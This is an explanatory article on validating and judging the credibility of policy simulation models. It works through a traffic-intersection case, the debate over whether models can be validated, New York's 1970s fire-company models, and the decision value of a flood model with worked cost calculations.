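# Validation and credibility of simulation models used in policy decisions

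## What validating a policy model means

A simulation model is a computer program that imitates how a system behaves over time, so people can test options before trying them on the real system. Governments use such models to set emission limits, plan energy supply and choose public health measures, usually because nobody can observe each option's effects in advance. Validation means checking whether a model's behaviour matches the real system's closely enough for the decision it is meant to inform.

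Official concern with the subject is about fifty years old. In 1974, the US Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to investigate whether the government's computer models were correct, partly because officials had used simulation to draw up a plan for energy independence (Sargent and Balci, 2017, *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*).

### The basic terms

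Sargent and Balci found that writers of the 1960s often swapped "verification" and "validation" or used one word for both. The meanings common since the late 1980s are easiest to see in a small case, such as the one Balci (1998) follows from beginning to end in *Verification, Validation and Testing*. Drivers in Blacksburg, Virginia, complained about long rush-hour waits at the intersection of Prices Fork Road and Toms Creek Road. The town hired a consulting firm, which built a simulation of the intersection and used it to compare traffic-light timings.

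The *intended use* of a model is the particular decision or question that someone will use its results for. All the other terms depend on it. In Blacksburg, the intended use was choosing a timing that would bring rush-hour waits down to an acceptable level.

*Verification* means checking that the modellers carried out each step, from the problem statement to the running code, as they intended. For example, they might check that the simulated cars in lane 1 stop when their light turns red, as the design requires. *Validation* means comparing the model's behaviour with the system's, such as by checking whether the simulated waits under the current timing resemble those that a person with a stopwatch would record at the roadside. Balci tells the two apart by whether a check makes this comparison between model and system.

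*Credibility* is the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies in a model's results for an intended use. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, adds that it depends on the stakes of the decision as well as on how much is known about the system. A model that is credible under some conditions may not be credible under others. The Blacksburg consultants assumed that cars arrive at a constant average rate, which is reasonable within the evening rush hour but wrong over a whole day, so a good match at rush hour gives the town no reason to trust the model at noon. A model's domain of applicability is the set of conditions under which it has been tested and found suitable. The Society for Computer Simulation's Technical Committee on Model Credibility defined the term in *Terminology for model credibility*.

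*Accreditation* is an official decision that people may use a model for a stated purpose. The US Department of Defense's current instruction, DoD (2024), requires accreditation for every model that supports the department's decisions, and a record of who made the decision to accredit. Blacksburg's town officials accepted the results without accreditation, which would have meant a signed statement that the town may use this model only to choose rush-hour timings.

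### The life cycle of a simulation study

Balci attaches a check to every stage of a study. The table shows these stages for the Blacksburg case, and its last column states each check as a question about the intersection.

| Stage | What the consultants did | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Formulated problem | Turned complaints into an objective: cut the average wait in each travel path to an acceptable level at rush hour, by new timings, stop signs, flashing lights or new lanes | Formulated problem: does the statement contain the whole of the town's problem? |
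| Proposed technique | Compared solution methods and chose simulation for its ratio of benefits to cost | Feasibility: can simulation answer the question at a sensible price? |
| System and objectives definition | Kept vehicle arrivals in 11 lanes; left out pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles as negligible | System and objectives: is the boundary in the right place? |
| Conceptual model | Listed the assumptions about how the intersection works | Model qualification: are the assumptions good enough for this use? |
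| Input data | Measured gaps between cars, turns and travel times, and fitted probability distributions to the gaps | Data: do the distributions resemble real rush-hour traffic? |
| Communicative model (a design that others can read) | Laid out lanes, lights and rules over an aerial photograph | Communicative model: does the design match the concept? |
| Programmed model | Had software translate the design into a program | Programmed model: does the code follow the design? |
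| Experiment design | Chose 14 average waiting times to measure, three timings to compare and 30 runs | Experiment design: can these runs separate the timings? |
| Experimental model | Ran 1,000 vehicles to warm up the model, then recorded 10,000 | Experimental model: does it behave like the intersection? |
| Presentation | Showed the town the waits under each timing | Presentation: do the officials get an accurate reading of the results? |

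After the results are presented, the decision makers judge whether they are acceptable. The stages don't follow a strict order, since the team may have to go back several stages if it finds a fault at any check. Balci compares a team that leaves all its checking to the end with a teacher who gives only a final exam, when it is too late to help a failing student.

The Blacksburg study's experiment looked for the timing with the lowest wait in every lane, and no timing achieved that. The town could still decide, because the problem statement had asked for *acceptable* waits, and one alternative gave acceptable waits in every travel path. If the problem statement had required the lowest wait in every lane, the same runs would have left the officials without an answer.

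### How a study goes wrong

A *type I error* is rejecting results that are good enough, so the town turns down a sound model and pays for more modelling. A *type II error* is accepting results that are not good enough, so the town installs a timing that makes the queues longer. Sargent and Balci connect these names to their earlier work, which treated validation as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model is valid. The probability of rejecting a valid model, α, is the model builder's risk, and the probability of accepting an invalid one, β, is the model user's risk. With a fixed amount of data, a tester can usually lower one risk only by raising the other, which is a reason for users to have a say in how the two are balanced.

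A *type III error* is solving the wrong problem. Balci defines it as occurring when the formulated problem does not contain all of the actual one. Suppose that people in Blacksburg also had trouble crossing the road on foot. A signal timing that cut drivers' waits by shortening the pedestrian phase would meet the written objective but leave the town worse off. Comparing simulated with measured vehicle waits would not reveal the mistake, because that does not test the objective. The remedy is to examine the problem statement itself, for which Balci cites 38 indicators.

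*Structural error* is a fault in a model's equations or causal assumptions that no choice of parameter values can fix. For example, the Blacksburg model assumes a constant arrival rate, so a simulation of a whole day will have no rush hour, whatever the rate is.

Structural errors are dangerous because calibration, the adjustment of parameters until output fits the data, can hide them. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of groundwater models against events some years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. The usual causes in such cases were a wrong conception of the system or a change in it that the modellers had not foreseen. Five cases from one field are limited evidence, but they do show that a model can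 fit past data well and still be wrong about how the system works. Rykiel writes that a modeller whose model fails a test can recalibrate it, revise its structure, restrict its use to conditions where it passes, or declare it invalid. Recalibration is tempting because it is quick, but when the fault is structural, it improves the fit without correcting the fault.

### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

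A user who wants to *predict a quantity* relies on the number itself, for example to judge whether the average wait in lane 4 will fall below 60 seconds. The evidence must be a record of the model's errors on that quantity, under conditions and over a length of time similar to those of the intended use.

A user who wants to *rank options* needs only the order to be right. If a model overstates every wait by a fifth, true waits of 50 and 60 seconds come out as 60 and 72, and the better timing still ranks first. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, describes a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands that was deliberately built to predict the consequences of water policies only coarsely, which may be enough for choosing between them. But a close match with present conditions is weak support for a ranking, because two models can agree about today's waits and disagree about the effect of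 a longer green light. A ranking needs evidence that the model responds correctly to whatever the policy would change, for instance that it reproduces the waits before and after an earlier change of timing. The order of the options should also stay the same under plausible changes in the inputs. The Blacksburg consultants sensibly used the same random numbers for every timing, so that no option looked better because of a lucky draw of traffic.

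The town's criterion mixed these uses. Finding the best timing requires the model to rank the options correctly, whereas judging whether that timing is acceptable requires accurate absolute values. A model whose estimates were consistently a fifth too high could identify the best timing but lead the town to reject it wrongly.

*Exploring scenarios* means working out what would follow if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. Rykiel repeats a colleague's description of the simulation model as an "assumption analyzer". Evidence of forecasting accuracy matters less for this use. A checker needs to know that the results follow from the stated assumptions (largely a matter of verification), that each assumption is defensible, and that the scenarios include the ones that could change the decision.

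Problems arise when people use results for a purpose other than the one they were produced for. *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* reports the complaint that people typically treat long-term policy models as precise predictors and ignore the uncertainties.

### Whether validation is possible at all

Oreskes and colleagues, two earth scientists and a philosopher, argued in 1994 that a model cannot be validated, at least in the sense that many modellers intended. At the time, officials were describing models of nuclear waste sites as valid, and a US appeals court had faulted the government for using a model to set power-plant emission limits without trying to determine whether the model was reliable.

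Their argument starts from the meaning of "verify", which is to establish as true. One can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every symbol has a fixed meaning. A groundwater model is an open system because its builders have incomplete data on the rock, apply small-scale measurements to blocks metres or kilometres across, and need further assumptions even to interpret their instrument readings. If the output disagrees with observation, they know that something is wrong but often cannot tell what.

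A model's output can match the data even if the model is wrong. More than one model can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other unnoticed. Reasoning that "if the model is right, we will see this; we see this; so the model is right" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose someone promises to stay at home and write if it rains. Finding them at home writing does not prove that it is raining. Observations can therefore *confirm* a model only by degrees, in the sense of making it more probable. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that they help researchers to see where data are most needed and to challenge what they already believe.

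Rykiel replied two years later that this is the wrong standard. He uses validation to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements, which does not require proving the model true. He concedes that a modeller cannot validate a model's theoretical content, but the modeller can state the purpose, criteria and context beforehand and then test whether the model meets the criteria. A model may meet the criteria for prediction even if scientists reject its account of the causes.

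Parker thinks that even talk of "confirming" a model is misleading, because modellers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. In her view, they should instead test whether the model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that when a certain kind of user applies it in a certain way, under certain circumstances, the purpose is very likely to be achieved. Past success on another task may then be weak evidence that a model is adequate for this one. Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them for some other variables.

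Oreskes and colleagues anticipated a version of this reply. They objected that if "adequate" means adequate for complying with a regulation, someone must still decide whether the regulation is adequate and what counts as acceptable. This is a good objection, because an agency that sets its own criteria can loosen them until its model passes. Stating the criteria in advance, as Rykiel demands, makes such loosening visible but doesn't settle who should set them. Wallis (2026) raises a related worry in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, arguing that fitness for purpose can fail as a test when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Her case is microbiome research, but policy models often pass from builder to user in much the same way.

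The two sides are closer in their logic than their vocabulary suggests. Both hold that a match with data never proves a model true, and both want the model's limits written down. Rykiel's standard is workable, and it is the better guide for deciding whether to use a model. But it works best when testers can try the model under conditions like those in which it will be used. A policy is meant to change the context, and Rykiel himself says that a change of context calls for a new validation.

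### Why policy models are harder to check

An engineer who doubts a model of a bridge component can usually build the component, load it until it breaks, and repeat the test. A policy model is harder to test because a government can observe only what happens under the policy it chooses, not what would have happened under the alternatives. Even in Blacksburg, the consultants could compare the model with measured waits only under the existing timing. A town can try a new timing for a week and change it back, but a government cannot do this with most national policies. An academic interviewed for *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a case study of minimum alcohol prices in the UK, observed that many population-wide measures do not lend themselves to randomised trials, so modelling has to come first.

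People also change their behaviour in response to policies. If the new timing in Blacksburg shortens the wait, drivers who used to avoid the intersection may come back to it. The decision that the model supported would then raise the arrival rates that the model took as fixed. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of models of whole energy systems, argues that human and political choices are far less likely than physical processes to follow unchanging laws. It also describes a problem with hindcasts, in which modellers run a model over a past period and compare the output with what happened. To do this properly for an energy system, they would need to know what information each decision maker had at the time, which nobody can recover.

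Data are also scarce, because a country has only one history and an unprecedented policy has no past results to compare with a model's predictions. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* reports a suggested way around this. Since decision models are meant to improve decisions rather than predict events, one could compare the results of decisions made with and without a model. In principle this is the right test of usefulness, but it requires many similar decisions, some made with a model and some without, which is not possible for a one-time choice such as a government's energy strategy.

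## Checking that the model addresses the right problem

The first check in Balci's life cycle takes place before anyone builds a model. An analyst turns a client's description of a difficulty into the formulated problem, a written statement of the problem the model will address. If the statement leaves out part of the real problem, this is a type III error. Balci and Nance (1983), in *Formulated Problem Verification As an Explicit Requirement of Model Credibility*, set out a procedure for writing the statement and a questionnaire for checking it. They published a journal article on the same approach in 1985.

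### Why later checks miss a type III error

Validation compares a model with the real system as the analysts have defined it. Balci points out that a model can pass even if the analysts drew the system's boundary in the wrong place or chose the wrong objective. For example, if the problem in Blacksburg is that people have trouble crossing the street on foot, another month of traffic counts that leave out pedestrians would only make the model look more convincing.

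Other checks also miss omissions in the problem statement. A program that passes every verification test still leaves out whatever the problem statement left out. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input changes the result, but only for inputs the model includes.

Someone who knows the real problem can still catch the mistake. A council member who walks to work might ask about the crossing when the consultants present their results, though by then the town has paid for the model. If nobody asks, either the study can end unsuccessfully, or the decision makers can accept the results and add a type II error to the type III error of solving the wrong problem (Balci, 1994, *Validation, verification, and testing techniques throughout the life cycle*).

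### Writing the problem down

Balci and Nance divide problems by the kind of solution they need. A prescriptive solution is a recommended course of action, while a descriptive one is an account of how a system behaves under stated conditions. Blacksburg's problem was prescriptive because the aim was to decide how to run the intersection. Predicting how long drivers would wait if traffic grew by a tenth would have been a descriptive problem.

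For a descriptive problem, the analyst has to write down the quantity wanted, the conditions and the accuracy required. A prescriptive problem also needs a written list of options, the limits on them and a rule for choosing. The rule is easy to forget because a simulation doesn't supply one. Balci notes that all simulation models are descriptive, so someone must reason from the simulated waits to a decision.

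Balci's lecture slides, *Problem Formulation*, give six guidelines for the work, which look like this at the intersection:

1. Draw a boundary large enough to hold every essential part of the problem. The consultants drew theirs around vehicles in 11 lanes.
2. Gather information within the boundary. The town already had complaints, but they came from drivers.
3. Identify the stakeholders and decision makers. The town decides and drivers wait, but ambulance crews, cyclists and people on foot use the same junction.
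4. Write down what each of them wants. Drivers want shorter waits, and someone crossing on foot wants a long enough gap in the traffic.
5. Specify the constraints, such as the budget or the land available for a new lane.
6. State every assumption explicitly, for instance that the complaints about rush hour are the only ones that matter.

The consultants thought pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles were negligible. That is a good reason to leave them out of a calculation of car waits, but a poor reason to leave them out of the problem, because the new timing can make people worse off even if they have no effect on the traffic.

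The experiment also covered fewer options than the formulated problem allowed. It compared only light timings, so it could not have shown whether stop signs or an extra lane would do better.

### How the error arises, and how reviewers score it

Balci's slides distinguish between formulated problems that have nothing in common with the real problem and those that contain only part of it. Both count as type III errors. The partial kind is probably harder to notice, because the results are about something the client cares about.

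The slides list 20 possible causes. Some come from the people the analyst talks to, who may describe a personal grievance as the general problem, withhold information or deliberately mislead the analyst. Others come from the system, where the cause of a problem may be far from its effect or hidden behind a more obvious cause. The analyst can also be at fault, most plausibly by shaping the problem to suit a favourite technique. A problem statement that was right when the study began may also be out of date by the end.

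Balci recommends looking for hidden causes by drawing a network of everything that might produce the reported problem. For Blacksburg, the network might link long waits to the timing of the traffic lights, turning cars that block a lane, and a large employer whose workers all leave at five o'clock. If the employer were the main cause, staggering working hours might shorten the waits more than any change to the lights.

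Reviewers then go through the questionnaire. Balci and Nance designed its indicators to measure the probability of failing to solve the actual problem, the acceptability of the possible outcomes, and how well the problem is structured. The version in the slides has 41 questions, three more than the original. It has one question for each of the 20 causes, nine about objectives, and three each about stakeholders, constraints, data and assumptions.

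Balci suggests using the questionnaire in audits, inspections, reviews and walkthroughs, which are meetings where a team goes through the documents with their author. Several questions ask whether the reviewer knows of a stakeholder or constraint the analyst missed, so the analyst can't sensibly answer them alone. In Blacksburg, an ambulance driver or someone who crosses the road every day would be a more useful reviewer than a second traffic engineer.

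The table applies five of the questions to the intersection. The scores are invented for illustration and range from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better.

| Question | Evidence from Blacksburg | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the boundary include the whole problem? | Leaves out everyone who is not in an ordinary vehicle | 20 |
| How well are the objectives stated? | Names the measure, the place and the time of day, but gives no figure for an "acceptable" wait | 70 |
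| Did a solution technique influence the formulation? | Lists options that need no simulation, such as stop signs | 90 |
| Do any constraints make the problem impossible to solve? | Asks for acceptable waits, which is easier to meet than the lowest wait in every lane | 80 |
| Could the statement be out of date? | The consultants expected no change at the intersection during the study | 90 |

Scoring schemes for models commonly combine individual scores into category scores and an overall score, and pass the model if these exceed a chosen mark. The five scores above average 70, so with a pass mark of 60 for the average, the formulation would pass even though it leaves out the pedestrians.

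Averaging the scores is a poor way to detect a type III error, because the error occurs if *any* essential part of the problem is missing, and a clear objective does not make up for a missing group of people. It makes more sense to investigate before continuing if the boundary, the stakeholders or the objectives score low. Here, someone could count the people at the crossing for an hour. If three people cross, the exclusion is probably harmless and the score should rise, but if 300 cross, the consultants need to redefine the problem.

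### Questions for a policy model

The same questions apply to a government's model, though the answers are usually harder to get. For example, an energy ministry might commission a model of grants for home insulation.

A reviewer should start by asking who makes the decision. The minister may set the size of the grant while the treasury sets the total budget. If so, a model that lets the budget vary doesn't match the decision that either of them faces. The reviewer should also ask which options are available. If the model compares only grants of 30%, 50% and 70%, it can't show whether the money would do more good if the ministry spent it on heat pumps. The comparison should also include no grant, since some people would insulate their homes without one.

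The check needs to establish the date of the decision and the date by which the policy has to work. A model delivered after the budget vote can no longer serve its intended use. The second date matters because a grant that looks excellent over 20 years may achieve little in the next two winters if there aren't enough installers.

The choice of outcome measure deserves the most time. The ministry could count insulated homes, energy saved or the heating bills of poor households, and these can move in different directions, for instance if people keep their homes warmer after insulating them. The US Forest Service's checklist for problem statements requires measures that reliably indicate success or failure, and objectives that address the true cause of the problem. Allen, in guidance for the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference, says that measurable objectives must determine the model's outputs.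 In practice, a team often adopts as its objective whatever an existing model calculates.

It also helps to ask what result would change the decision. *Clarifying the Measurement Problem*, a book chapter on what to settle before measuring anything, recommends finding out whether there is a threshold above which one action is better and below which another is. If the minister would approve the grant at any plausible level of savings, the model has no decision to inform. (The same question is worth asking about the milestone in an AI forecast or the purpose of a compute threshold.)

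Balci's slides separate active stakeholders, who will interact with the solution once it is running, from passive ones, who won't. Their examples of passive stakeholders are developers, owners, manufacturers and others on the supplying side. A policy model needs a wider search for stakeholders, because people who lose from a policy may have no part in commissioning or running it. Tenants, for example, could face higher rents after their landlord insulates the building.

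Finally, the reviewer should ask the team to list everything it left out and why. As with the Blacksburg pedestrians, the reasons for each omission need to show both that the omitted factor has little effect on the model's output and that the policy has little effect on that factor.

### New York's fire companies

The fire models that analysts built for New York City in the 1970s show how much can depend on an outcome measure. In 1968, the city's fire department and the New York City-Rand Institute, a research centre linked to the RAND Corporation, began a joint project to cope with soaring demand for fire services. According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues, 1975), the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies in November 1972 and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began to send fewer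 companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious.

The analysts looked for areas where fire engines arrived faster than in other areas of similar hazard. A company there was a candidate for closure if response times without it would still be as good as elsewhere. To predict the effect of a closure, the analysts needed a model of travel time. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) predicts average travel time from a region's area, the number of companies stationed in it, the rate of alarms and the total time companies spend on each alarm.

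A rough calculation shows how these inputs work together. Multiplying the alarm rate λ by the company time per alarm S gives the average number of companies that are busy. Subtracting this from the number stationed, N, gives the number free to respond. If the free companies are spread evenly over an area A, the typical distance to a fire grows with the square root of the area per free company:

distance ∝ √(A / (N − λS))

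In an invented district with ten companies, four alarms an hour and half an hour of company time per alarm, two companies are busy on average and eight are free. Closing one leaves seven free and raises the typical distance by about 7%. With 12 alarms an hour, only four companies are free on average, and closing one raises the distance by about 15%. So this kind of model does reflect the larger effect of a closure in a busy district.

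RAND reported that it had validated its travel-time model in New York, and that recent changes in the number and location of fire companies were based partly on this analysis. But accurate predictions of travel time could not show whether travel time was the right thing to measure. Residents presumably want fewer deaths and less damage, and a faster fire engine is valuable to them because it helps reduce both.

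The modellers knew about this gap. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discuss using internal measures of performance as stand-ins for global ones, and the difficulty of handling loss of life, which is important but rare. RAND later studied the link between distance and damage directly in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), using records of 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. The study estimates that 3 to 7% of fires had already destroyed more than 15% of a building's contents when the department dispatched its first company. For the rest, the time until help arrived could still determine whether the fire became serious. RAND published these initial findings five years after the 1972 closures, but the publication date doesn't show when the analysts first examined the data or what they told the city.

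The best-known critics are Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. They called the work pseudoscience in a 1977 pamphlet. The publisher Verso gives the broadest version of their charge in its introduction to Wallace and Wallace (2017), *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, saying that the recommendations to reduce fire services between 1969 and 1976 were largely to blame for the fires that burned much of the South Bronx.

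If the Wallaces are right, the model had a more serious fault than an imperfect outcome measure. It took the alarm rate as an input, so it could not predict the increase in fires that they attribute to the cuts.

Four of the modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, *Management Science*, 1980). They objected that the critique repeated allegations the Wallaces had been making for more than three years, and that it was not really about Chaiken's paper on transferring the models to other agencies. In a later review of the field, Green and Kolesar (himself one of the original modellers) count the New York work among its early successes and say that many other cities adopted the models and strategies. Adoption shows that fire departments found the models useful, but it is weak evidence that the models measured the right thing.

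These sources don't establish that the closures caused the fires. Demand was already soaring when the project began in 1968, so the closures of 1972 cannot have started the rise, though they could have made it worse. Testing this would require comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that kept them. The case against the formulation is stronger because it relies only on the modellers' own publications, which show that they used a measure they knew to be a stand-in and a model that took the number of alarms as given. A reviewer with Balci's questionnaire would have had good reason to ask about both.

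In May 2026, Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* announced simulation tools for testing changes to the city's emergency medical service before the fire department makes them. One aim is to shorten the time between a 911 call and the patient's arrival at hospital. To judge whether this is the right measure, someone should check how closely it tracks patients' outcomes, and for which conditions.

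### What the procedure cannot do

The scores are subjective because questions such as "How realistic are the objectives?" have no fixed scale. Two careful reviewers may give 40 and 80 without either making a mistake. The written reasons are therefore more useful than the numbers, and a wide disagreement between reviewers deserves more attention than their average score.

Reviewers can also find only the omissions they think of, because nobody has a complete description of the real problem to compare with the written one. If they list no omissions on the questionnaire, the written description may still be incomplete. Their answers are better evidence that it is complete if the reviewers include people who will live with the policy.

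A deeper difficulty is that the procedure assumes there is one actual problem to find, when in public policy there may be several. A city short of money may think a district has too many fire companies, while the people who live there are worried about the number of fires. The questionnaire can reveal such a conflict, and reviewers use it to say whether they agree with the weights given to competing objectives, but it can't determine whose objectives should count for more. Someone with the authority to decide that has to do so, preferably in writing and before the model produces any results.

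The sponsor may not want to reopen the question. It may have already announced its preferred options, or have an objective it would rather not write down. In *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, Swersey and colleagues describe an analysis in Trenton, New Jersey, which found that the city could improve fire protection with fewer fire companies. The mayor gave in to political pressure in an election year and dropped the plan. They present this as politics obstructing good analysis, and it may well be. But the mayor's need for public support was part of the decision from the start, and an analyst who had asked about it could have looked for a plan that residents would accept.

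A consultant who asks whether the client has posed the right problem may lose future work from that client. Balci recommends that the sponsor hire an independent third party to run the final acceptance tests. This protects against a developer testing its own model too leniently, but the third party still answers to the sponsor and will normally test what the contract specifies. A government that wants the problem formulation examined can publish the problem statement before modelling begins and invite objections from people outside the contract.

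## Deciding how good the model has to be

If the problem statement names the options and the rule for choosing between them, analysts can also work out how accurate the model must be. Every policy model is wrong in some respects. Whether those faults matter depends on whether decision-makers would choose better, on average, with the model than without it.

Weil (1983) contrasted two ways of judging a model in *What is an Adequate Model?*. In the tradition of classical statistics, modellers try to maximise the correlation between simulated and historical values, and they call a model invalid if the correlation falls below a threshold, which stays the same whatever the model is used for. In decision theory, they judge a model by how valuable its information is to someone who has a choice to make.

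### The value of a model's information

In an invented example, a river town can put up temporary barriers whenever a storm approaches. This costs £20,000 and prevents £100,000 of damage if the storm causes a flood. One storm in ten does, so the town loses an average of £10,000 per storm if it never uses the barriers and spends £20,000 per storm if it always does. Without further information, its best policy is never to use them.

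An engineer then offers the town a simulation of the river. It warns before 80% of the storms that cause floods and 10% of the storms that don't. In 1,000 storms, the town would get 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, and the model would miss 20 floods. Putting up the barriers 170 times would cost £3.4 million and the missed floods would cost £2 million, for an average of £5,400 per storm. The model would therefore save the town £4,600 per storm.

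The general formula for the value of a model's information is:

V = Σ_y P(y) · max_a [ Σ_s P(s | y) · u(a, s) ] − max_a [ Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s) ]

Here *a* is an option (barriers or no barriers), *s* is what might happen (flood or no flood), and u(a, s) is the value of the result, in this case the town's costs counted as a negative number. P(s) is the chance of each event before anyone looks at the model. The model's output is *y* (warning or no warning), P(y) is how often that output occurs, and P(s | y) is the chance of each event once the town has seen the output. The term max_a means the town takes the option with the highest expected value. The part before the minus sign is the town's expected value if it sees the output before choosing, and the part after it is the expected value if the town chooses without the model. The model is worth having if V exceeds the cost of building, checking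 and running it.

The formula also gives the most that any model can be worth. With perfect warnings, the town would put up the barriers only for the 100 real floods, at an average cost of £2,000 per storm. So it should never pay more than £8,000 per storm for any flood model.

Now suppose that the model gives false alarms before 40% of harmless storms. The town would put up its barriers 440 times in 1,000 storms, and its average cost would rise to £10,800, which is £800 worse than having no model. The break-even false-alarm rate, F, is the one that brings the cost back to £10,000:

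£20,000 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × F) + £100,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = £10,000

This gives F ≈ 36%.

Strictly speaking, V can't be negative, because a town that knew about the 40% rate would ignore the warnings and be no worse off than before. It loses £800 per storm only if it obeys them, perhaps because it believes the rate is 10%. A poor model therefore does harm when people trust it more than they should.

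### Why the same model suits one user and not another

Suppose the barriers cost only £5,000 to put up. Without a model, the town would now put them up for every storm, since £5,000 is less than the £10,000 it would otherwise lose on average. With the 40% model, it would pay an average of £4,200 per storm, so the model is now worth using even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

| | 10% false alarms | 40% false alarms |
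|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood after a warning | 47% | 18% |
| Chance of a flood after no warning | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Cost per storm if barriers cost £20,000 (£10,000 without a model) | £5,400 | £10,800 |
| Cost per storm if barriers cost £5,000 (£5,000 without a model) | £2,850 | £4,200 |

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem, and Allan Murphy did much of the classic work on it. The solution is to act whenever the chance of the event is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. If putting up the barriers costs £20,000, that ratio is 20%. After a warning from the 40% model, the chance of a flood is still only 18%, so the warning doesn't justify putting them up. If the cost is £5,000, the ratio is 5%, and the same warning justifies putting them up.

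A model is useful only if its output can move the probability across the user's ratio. The 40% model can help towns whose barriers cost between about £3,600 and £18,200. Whatever the model predicts, a town with cheaper barriers should put them up for every storm, and one with more expensive barriers should never use them.

Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value to the people who use it. In the example, the river model with 10% false alarms is right about 89% of storms and cuts the town's costs by almost half. Always predicting "no flood" is right about 90% of storms but is worthless to the town, so a reviewer who ranked the two by their share of correct predictions would choose the wrong one.

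Most policy models estimate a quantity instead of giving a warning, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose an insulation programme costs £50 million and a model puts its benefits at £90 million. The programme is still worthwhile unless the true benefits are more than 44% below the estimate. If the estimate were £60 million, an error of 17% could reverse the decision. So a reviewer should work out how large an error would change the choice before deciding how small the model's errors need to be.

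### The cost of each error and the price of another study

The same approach shows how sure a user has to be before accepting a model. Suppose that the town knows the river model has a false-alarm rate of either 10% or 40%, but not which. If it rejects the model and the rate is 10%, it makes a type I error and loses a saving of £4,600 per storm. If it accepts the model and the rate is 40%, it makes a type II error and pays £800 more than it needed to. It should accept the model if its confidence that the model is good, *q*, satisfies:

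q > cost of type II error / (cost of type I error + cost of type II error)

In this case, the threshold is 800 / 5,400, or about 15%. If the chance that the model is good is higher than that, the town should use it, even if it is probably bad, because the town has much more to gain than to lose. If using a bad model (a type II error) cost nine times as much as rejecting a good one (a type I error), the town would need to be 90% sure the model was good. An agency that requires 95% confidence in every model is in effect treating a type II error as 19 times as costly as a type I error. That may be right for a nuclear waste site, but it is hard to defend as a general rule.

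A validation study is worth paying for only if it might change what the user does. If the town thinks the two false-alarm rates are equally likely, it should already be using the model, at an expected cost of £8,100 per storm. A study that revealed the true rate would have a 50% chance of showing that the model is bad, in which case the town would stop using it and save £800 per storm. The study is therefore worth £400 per storm, or £40,000 if the town expects to use the model for 100 storms.

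A less reliable study may be worth nothing. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever rate is the true one. An unfavourable result would lower the town's confidence in the model from 50% to 20%, which is still above the 15% threshold, so the town would keep using the model whatever the result. A study of this kind has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the town should pay anything for it.

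If the barriers cost £5,000, even a perfect study of the false-alarm rate would be worthless, because the model is worth using at either rate. Anyone asked to fund more validation can ask the team which result would change the decision and how likely that result is. They should also count the savings a town would lose by waiting for the study before using the model.

### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science have reached a similar conclusion without putting a price on the model. Parker's test is whether using the model is very likely to achieve the purpose. That depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on how well the model matches the system. A river model that takes two days to run can be extremely accurate and still be inadequate for a town with six hours' notice of a storm.

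She separates this reliability from success on a single occasion. A town that plans to rely on a flood model needs to see its record over many storms, because one correct prediction shows only that the model succeeded once.

Because errors can cancel out, a fault in one part of a model doesn't always make the whole inadequate. For example, a river model might overestimate rainfall and underestimate how much of the rain reaches the river. Correcting only the rainfall could make its flood warnings worse. It is therefore difficult to check a model one component at a time without knowing how the components are supposed to work together.

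Parker uses a study of the Rhine delta as an example of an assessment. The model had to run quickly because the planners wanted to compare many water policies within a five-year programme. The evaluators checked whether, for past years, it correctly put the water in important lakes above or below the level at which serious damage begins. They couldn't test its predictions for the rest of the century, so they changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting reduction in flood damage was plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate because it had passed all the checks, but didn't explain why those checks were enough. Assessments often omit this explanation, and calculating the harm each kind of error would do can help to supply it.

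The two standards can lead to different conclusions. The river model with 40% false alarms is wrong about 38% of storms, so it is not very likely to predict correctly. But if the barriers cost £5,000, the town should use it. The standards lead to the same conclusion if the town states its purpose as reducing its average costs instead of predicting floods, which is another reason to write down the intended use precisely.

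The same knowledge from climate models can be good enough for one policy decision and not for another. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, criticise UKCP09, a set of detailed climate projections that the UK launched in 2009. But they add that even a rough idea of what is likely to happen may be enough for mitigation (efforts to limit climate change). A government can decide to cut emissions without knowing how hot London will be on a particular day in 2080, while an engineer choosing the size of a drain needs much more local detail.

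Joel Katzav doubts that the adequacy standard can be used for climate models, because it often remains unclear whether a model can predict long-term changes accurately enough. He would ask only whether the model's results are real possibilities, meaning outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet than accurate prediction. That reply is reasonable if the people who commissioned a prediction are told that they have received only a possibility.

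### Who should set the threshold

The 15% threshold is based on the town's total costs, but those costs fall on different people. Each false alarm costs every taxpayer a little, while a missed flood may ruin a few households beside the river. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much weight to give each group's losses.

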